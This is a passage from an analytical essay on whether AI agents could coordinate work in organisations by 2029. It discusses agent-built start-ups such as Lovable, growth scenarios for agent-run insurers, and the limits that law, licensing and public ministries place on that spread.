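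Unlike factory motors, agents may also shorten some of the waits. They can book the laboratory as soon as a slot opens, prepare the certificate application overnight and find out which question is holding up the finance director. At OpenAI, researchers no longer had to wait for another team's office hours. But waits caused by law, physical tests or disagreements over money would mostly remain.

### Firms built around agents

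New companies have no old departments to reorganize. If firms designed around agents can do the work of established ones at lower cost, customers could switch to them, and AI would spread even if existing hospitals and insurers did not reorganize. In its June report, Anthropic said that firms of 100 people would likely come to do the work of 10,000 or more, with people still setting the direction.

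Some young companies achieve a lot with very few people. Lovable, a Swedish start-up whose software builds websites and apps from a description, said in July 2025 that it had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue eight months after launch, with 45 employees. That is over $2 million per employee. Lovable appears to be an extreme case. In research that Imas and colleagues cite, start-ups built around AI employed 25 percent fewer people than comparable ones, a far smaller reduction than the factor of 100 in Anthropic's scenario.

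Revenue per employee can also mislead, and Lovable's doesn't show that agents coordinate the work inside the company. Lovable rents its computing and AI models from other companies, so thousands of people it doesn't employ contribute to its product. Its customers like trying new AI tools and can sign up online without a salesperson or a lengthy contract. Its 45 employees can still coordinate largely by talking to each other.

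New firms would also have to grow very fast to matter by February 2029. Suppose agent-built insurers held 0.1 percent of their market in December 2026 and doubled their share every six months, much faster than insurers normally grow. They would hold about 2 percent by February 2029. They would first need licences, capital, and customers willing to trust a new company with a claim that may come twenty years later. The first organization to satisfy Suleyman's forecast might be a new insurer that had grown large by then, but it would still be unusual.

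Established organizations could adopt agents faster by buying services from new firms. An insurer might send simple claims to a supplier whose agents settle them, and keep its own staff for the rest. It would avoid rebuilding its claims department, but somebody would still have to decide which claims are simple and answer to the customer when the supplier gets one wrong. Ministries have fewer ways to avoid reorganizing. No start-up can compete with a tax authority or take over its legal duties, so the authority will have to change itself if agents are to coordinate its work by 2029.
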